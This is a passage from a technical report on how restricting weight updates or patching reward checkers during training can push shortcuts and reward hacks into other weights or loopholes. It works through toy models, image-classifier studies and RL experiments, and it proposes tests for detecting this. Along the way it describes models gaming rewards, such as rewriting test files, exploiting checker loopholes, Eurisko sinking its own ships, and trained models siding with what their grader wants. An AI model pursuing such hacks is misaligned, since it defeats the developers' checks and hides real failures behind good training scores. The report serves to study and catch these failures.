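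Something similar happened in the early 1980s with Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to hold back some ships as fuel tenders. Eurisko's fleets used warships for this and swapped them with damaged ships at the front. Starting in 1982, the organizers slowed these swaps, but their rule changes opened more loopholes than they closed. In one, a fleet sank its own damaged ships so that they would not reduce its agility.

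One proposed remedy is to treat the bans as examples of a broader rule. A cleaning robot told separately not to break white, blue and red vases could infer that it should not break any vases. This works when the intended rule is also the simplest one that fits the examples, but it can fail badly otherwise. If people reward the robot by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of its rewards may be that they come from the button, which would give the robot a reason to get the button pressed by any means. Arbital doubts that people could supply enough examples to cover everything they care about, and recommends listing permitted strategies instead of banned ones.

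Paul, a reader commenting on the article, accepts the basic point but thinks that maximizing an explicit goal while penalizing some bad solutions is such a hopeless design that nobody is likely to build advanced AI that way. On this view, the argument counts against one design and has little bearing on AI in general. The argument still applies to this report's subject, since restricting updates often means keeping a flawed objective and ruling out some of the bad solutions.

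### From plans to weight updates

Much of the argument about plans also applies to training. A restriction on updates doesn't change the objective, and a language model has far too many combinations of weights for anyone to check. But in the argument about plans, "nearest" means most similar to the banned option, whereas gradient descent tends towards solutions near the starting weights. After a restriction, the solution closest to those weights may be the intended one, as it is when an engineer freezes w2 in the two-weight example.

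Gradient descent is also a weaker search than planning. It follows the local slope, so it can miss a loophole that no series of improving steps leads to. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only the hacks that the policy produces. But if the trained model itself makes plans, the original argument applies to those plans, whatever limits the engineer placed on the model's weights.

Permitted changes are much easier to list for weights than for plans, because a model has a fixed number of weights and an engineer can choose a few to train and freeze the rest. But limiting which weights can change does not limit the model to permitted behaviours. In model editing, for example, only selected matrices may change, and the shortcut forms inside them.

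### How much one free suppressor matters

The two-weight example had only one weight that could cancel the stored knowledge. Suppose instead that there are k of these weights, called suppressors, so the output is w + u₁ + … + uₖ. The stored weight w starts at 3, every suppressor starts at 0, and training reduces the squared output to zero, as before.

The gradient is twice the output for every weight, so each step lowers all of them equally. If each has fallen by d when the output reaches zero, then 3 − (k + 1)d = 0 and d = 3/(k + 1). The stored weight therefore ends at

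3 − 3/(k + 1) = 3k/(k + 1)

Freezing suppressors reduces k. The table begins with nine free suppressors.

| Suppressors frozen | Stored weight | Each free suppressor | Output if one suppressor returns to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.70 | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 2.67 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 2.40 | −0.60 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 1.50 | −1.50 | 1.50 |
| 9 | 0 | (none) | 0 |

Freezing one suppressor hardly helps, because each of the other eight grows by 11%, and together they compensate almost fully. Half the knowledge survives even when only one suppressor is unfrozen. The training score is perfect in every row.

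Real substitutes are unlikely to be equally strong. If moving suppressor i by one unit changes the output by aᵢ, its gradient is aᵢ times the stored weight's, so it moves aᵢ times as far. Each unit of movement also has aᵢ times the effect, so the suppressor lowers the output aᵢ² times as much as the stored weight does. If S is the sum of aᵢ² over all the free suppressors, the stored weight ends at 3S/(S + 1).

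Suppose one suppressor has a strength of 3 and eight others each have a strength of 0.1. S is 9.08, and the stored weight ends at 2.70, the same as with nine equal suppressors. But freezing the strong suppressor lowers S to 0.08 and the stored weight to 0.22. Closing the main shortcut is therefore enough when the alternatives are weak, but it barely helps when they are about as strong as the main one.

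### Four conditions for displacement

The formula gives two conditions for displacement: there must be substitutes of similar strength, and the restriction must miss some of them.

The objective must also still reward the substitute. If it measured w² directly, the suppressors would have no gradient, however many were free. In Ward and colleagues' experiments, leaving a detected hack available had a similar effect, because other hacks could not add any reward.

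Finally, training must last long enough for the substitute hack to spread. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, each step multiplies the odds of a hack, relative to honest answers, by the same factor. If that factor is e^0.05 (about 5% growth per step), a hack with starting odds of 1 to 100 reaches even odds after ln(100)/0.05, or about 92 steps. One with starting odds of 1 to 1,000,000 takes about 276 steps. Closing the common hack therefore delays hacking by only about 184 steps, even though the remaining hack starts out 10,000 times rarer.

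The real delay could be longer, because the policy has to produce a hack before training can reinforce it. If each step uses 512 answers, a hack that occurs in one of every million answers appears about once every 2,000 steps.

### Closing one of several visual cues

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, an early study of displacement in image classifiers, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) created pictures of city cars and country cars. In the training pictures, the background matched the type of car 95% of the time, and so did a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The researchers then tried four methods that use labels for one or both cues to make a network rely on them less. The table shows the results for one of these methods, DI. The last three columns show how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, when a cue was misleading.

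| Cues labelled | Usual accuracy | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Background | 94.7 | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
| Object | 94.2 | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 |
| Both | 89.0 | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 |

Correcting for one cue more than doubled the loss of accuracy caused by the other. With another of the four methods, the loss was 3.9 times as large as in ordinary training. Labelling both cues avoided the problem but somewhat lowered usual accuracy. When both cues were misleading, however, correcting for either one helped a great deal.

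Measuring at different points in training can reveal different shortcuts. After one pass through the data, the network's predictions agreed with the background 82.6% of the time and with the object 60.6% of the time. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. EIIL, a method that infers the cue from a partly trained network, mostly corrected for the background when it used the network after one pass, and mostly for the object when it used the network after two. In each case, reliance on the other cue increased. An engineer who uses a single checkpoint to pick which weights to freeze could likewise reduce reliance on one cue while increasing reliance on another.

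*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains the pattern with a linear model. The model adds the strengths of the helpful cues, subtracts those of the misleading ones, and is right if the total is positive. Suppose the strengths are 1 for the car's shape, 3 for the background and 2.5 for the object. When only the object is misleading, the total is 1 + 3 − 2.5 = 1.5, and the model is right. Removing the background cue lowers the total to 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, and the model is wrong, because the background no longer offsets the object.

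In general, removing a helpful cue of strength s makes a right answer wrong exactly when the total was positive but no greater than s. The worst case, in which every remaining cue is misleading, always improves, and in the example its total rises from −4.5 to −1.5. Closing some of the shortcuts can be enough, because the model is right in every case once the shape's strength exceeds the combined strength of the remaining cues. The suppressor example is stricter because unlearning requires a stored weight of zero, not just a total with the right sign, and every free suppressor leaves some knowledge behind.

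Alavi found the same pattern in deep networks. In one test, pictures of cats and dogs contained eight artificial cues, and training with edited pictures removed the network's reliance on four of them. Accuracy on pictures where only the other four were misleading then fell by 42.4 points on average. Of the 15 combinations of those four cues, 11 became significantly harder and none became easier.

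In another test, on photographs of birds, removing the background cue during training raised the lowest accuracy in any group from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy with a misleading watermark fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. These studies changed the training data or its weighting rather than restricting updates, so results might differ for a frozen or projected network.

### Loopholes that work everywhere

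The next shortcut may depend more on which loopholes remain than on how many. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a small transformer by reinforcement learning on 64 multiplication problems. The program that checked its answers also accepted two wrong answers to each problem, one that was the same for every problem and one specific to that problem.

One patch made the checker reject the shared wrong answer, and another made it reject all the specific ones. Both removed the same number of errors, so counting the checker's mistakes would not distinguish them. At the learning rate a developer would choose without knowing the true accuracy, the model solved 98.7% of problems after the first patch and 90.9% after the second. At a learning rate three times as high, the gap grew from 8 points to 38, with a 95% interval of 22 to 55. The checker's reward stayed at 0.973 or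 higher in every case, so the problem would not have been visible in the training score.

All the problems share the same weights, so rewarding a wrong answer on one problem also tends to make that answer more likely on the others. Updates on problems where the checker rejects the answer make it less likely again. If the checker accepts it on every problem, nothing counteracts the increase. In a related experiment, each problem had its own copy of the network, and the amount of hacking no longer depended on how many problems accepted the same wrong answer.

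Sharing explains only part of the gap between the patches. A control with separate parameters for each problem still had a 6-point gap, which accounts for most of the difference at the lower learning rate. The network also has only about 100,000 weights, and the researchers planted the wrong answers in its earlier training. Still, the experiment gives a reason to fix a hack that works on every task, such as rewriting the test file, before the same number of errors that each affect one task.

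### Predicting which behaviours will spread

An engineer can estimate from a policy's current answers which behaviours the next update will encourage. Suppose an update makes each answer more likely in proportion to its current probability and to how far its reward exceeds the average. If z is 1 for answers with some trait and 0 for the rest, and η is the step size, the share of answers with the trait changes by about

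η × Cov(z, reward)

Suppose a policy writes eight answers to a programming problem. One is correct, two pass by rewriting the test, one passes by breaking another rule, and four fail. The average reward is 0.5, so the covariance between breaking the other rule and reward is 1/8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.0625. If the developer stops rewarding test rewriting, the average falls to 0.25 and the covariance rises to 1/8 × (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.094. Closing one hack therefore makes training reinforce both the other hack and the correct answer 50% more strongly, so what happens next depends on which of the two the policy can produce more often on new problems.

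*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives an update of this type, known in evolutionary biology as the Price equation. The paper found that the equation's estimates closely tracked changes in language models trained with GRPO. A trait can spread this way even if the reward doesn't target it, so the next unwanted behaviour may not be a hack.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward in general. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety likewise let reward-seeking dominate even when it was very rare at the start.

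This prediction matters to anyone who closes loopholes one at a time, because closing a loophole removes the reward for a habit that exploits it, but a general tendency to seek reward can still exploit the others. The evidence that training produces such a tendency is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that later versions of OpenAI's o3 from one training run sided more with what researchers had taught them their grader wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to replicate this with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

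### Step 1: measure the intended result separately

The tests below need at least three training runs: one without a restriction, one with the chosen restriction, and one with a random restriction of the same size.

The first step is to find a measure of the intended result that training does not optimize and that the shortcut would not satisfy. For reward hacking, this is the true reward. For an edited fact, it could include negated sentences, provided the unedited model handles negation well. If the training score is good and the original shortcut is gone, but the intended result is no better than without the restriction, the shortcut has probably moved.

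Checking only for the original shortcut does not establish that a model relies on relevant features. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, makes this point and notes that removing known shortcuts can lead a model to others. In Ward and colleagues' experiment, penalizing detected hacks led the model to other shortcuts.

It is also best to report results separately for each kind of case, because an average could hide opposite changes in accuracy. In the car pictures, dealing with the background improved accuracy when both the background and the object were misleading, but reduced it when only the object was.

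### Step 2: add a random control

Suppose an engineer freezes eight of the ten weights in the nine-suppressor example at random. There is an 80% chance that the stored weight is among them, in which case it stays at 3. Otherwise, the stored weight and one suppressor remain free, and the stored weight ends at 1.50. The average is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 2.70, the same as with nothing frozen. Freezing eight suppressors on purpose gives 1.50, so the improvement comes entirely from choosing which weights to freeze.

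If the chosen restriction does no better than the random one, the engineer has no evidence that its location mattered. If neither does better than the unrestricted run on the intended measure, the shortcut has probably moved to weights the restriction left free. If both do better by a similar amount, they probably do so by limiting learning in general.

The control has to match the real restriction closely. Alavi looked for visual cues by making an edit, such as replacing the background, and measuring how much the classifier's score changed. Ten of 30 placebo edits, which should not have mattered, seemed to reveal a cue when compared with minor pixel changes, but none did when compared with placebo edits of the same type.

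### Step 3: match the amount learned

A restriction often slows training, so runs with the same number of steps may have learned different amounts. In the suppressor example with a learning rate of 0.01, each step multiplies the output by 0.8 when all ten weights are free, but by 0.98 when only the stored weight is free. After 21 steps, the outputs are 0.03 and 1.96. The restricted run is moving toward the intended solution but still has most of its unlearning to do.

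A restriction can also look better than it is because it slows training, as with fine-tuning defences that keep a model safe by limiting what it learns. The engineer should therefore train each version to the same score on the objective before comparing them on the intended result. If the restriction helps when the versions have trained for the same number of steps, but not when they have reached the same score, it slowed the shortcut without closing it.

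The comparison should cover more than one learning rate. In the multiplication experiment, tripling the learning rate turned a modest difference between the patches into a very large one. One of the unrestricted runs should use a lower learning rate, as in Aguilar's tests of parameter masks.

### Step 4: look for growth in the unconstrained parts

The next step is to compare the weights that stayed free with the same weights in the unrestricted run. Some growth is normal, because the intended change must also use these weights. In unlearning, stronger suppression of the answer indicates displacement, and signed attribution can measure it. In the suppressor example, freezing one suppressor moves each of the others from −0.30 to −0.33, and freezing eight moves the last one to −1.50.

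Testing weights one at a time can miss displacement spread across many of them. With nine free suppressors, resetting one restores an output of only 0.30, while resetting all nine restores 2.70. The engineer should therefore add up the opposition across all free weights and reset them in groups.

Alavi had the same problem with the eight visual cues. A test that changed one cue at a time and counted how many predictions changed detected no cues in three of five runs, because the other cues outweighed the changed one. Measuring the change in the classifier's score instead detected all eight.

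In reinforcement learning, the unconstrained parts include behaviours that the monitor does not cover. Someone should read a sample of highly rewarded answers, label every questionable method of earning the reward, and track how common each becomes. The shortcut has moved if one of these methods becomes more common after the original hack disappears. A positive covariance between a method's use and the reward can be an early sign of this.

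### Step 5: train longer

A restriction that holds for a short run may only have delayed the shortcut. Deng and colleagues' looser projections and Wei and colleagues' frozen safety weights both failed in this way. The sign that a shortcut has moved is that the training score keeps rising while the intended result stalls or falls, but this happens later than in the unrestricted run.

The selection model gives a rough estimate of how long to train. The time a hack needs to spread is proportional to the logarithm of its initial rarity, so training three times as long gives hacks time to spread even if their starting odds are the cube of the original hack's. If a hack with starting odds of 1 to 100 took over after 92 steps, a run of 276 steps would give hacks with odds of 1 to 1,000,000 time to take over, provided the policy produced them early enough.

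Early measurements are a poor substitute for a longer run. An exploratory analysis in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) estimated at the start how five features of a policy's answers related to an outcome the paper calls rent, then used these estimates to account for how rent changed across six versions of training. The estimates matched the observed ranking early but not late. By step 200, rent had risen by 0.118 on average, while the estimates implied a fall of 0.011.

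### Step 6: retrain

Retraining changes the model, so it comes last and the engineer should do it on a copy. For unlearning, the engineer removes the restriction and runs the retraining test. If the knowledge returns about as strongly as it does after unrestricted unlearning, the restriction did not lead to erasure, even if the suppressors it targeted never formed.

The same idea works for the other uses. After safety-preserving fine-tuning, the engineer can train the model on more harmless data without the restriction and see whether refusals weaken faster than in the original model. For reward hacking, the engineer can remove the restriction, leave the loophole in place and continue training. If hacking then appears much sooner than it did in the unrestricted run, the restricted model had probably moved towards the hack without yet using it often.

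The engineer should repeat the test with different amounts of data and training. If there were nine equal suppressors, retraining that reset only one would restore a tenth of the original output, so a short test could miss most of the remaining knowledge.
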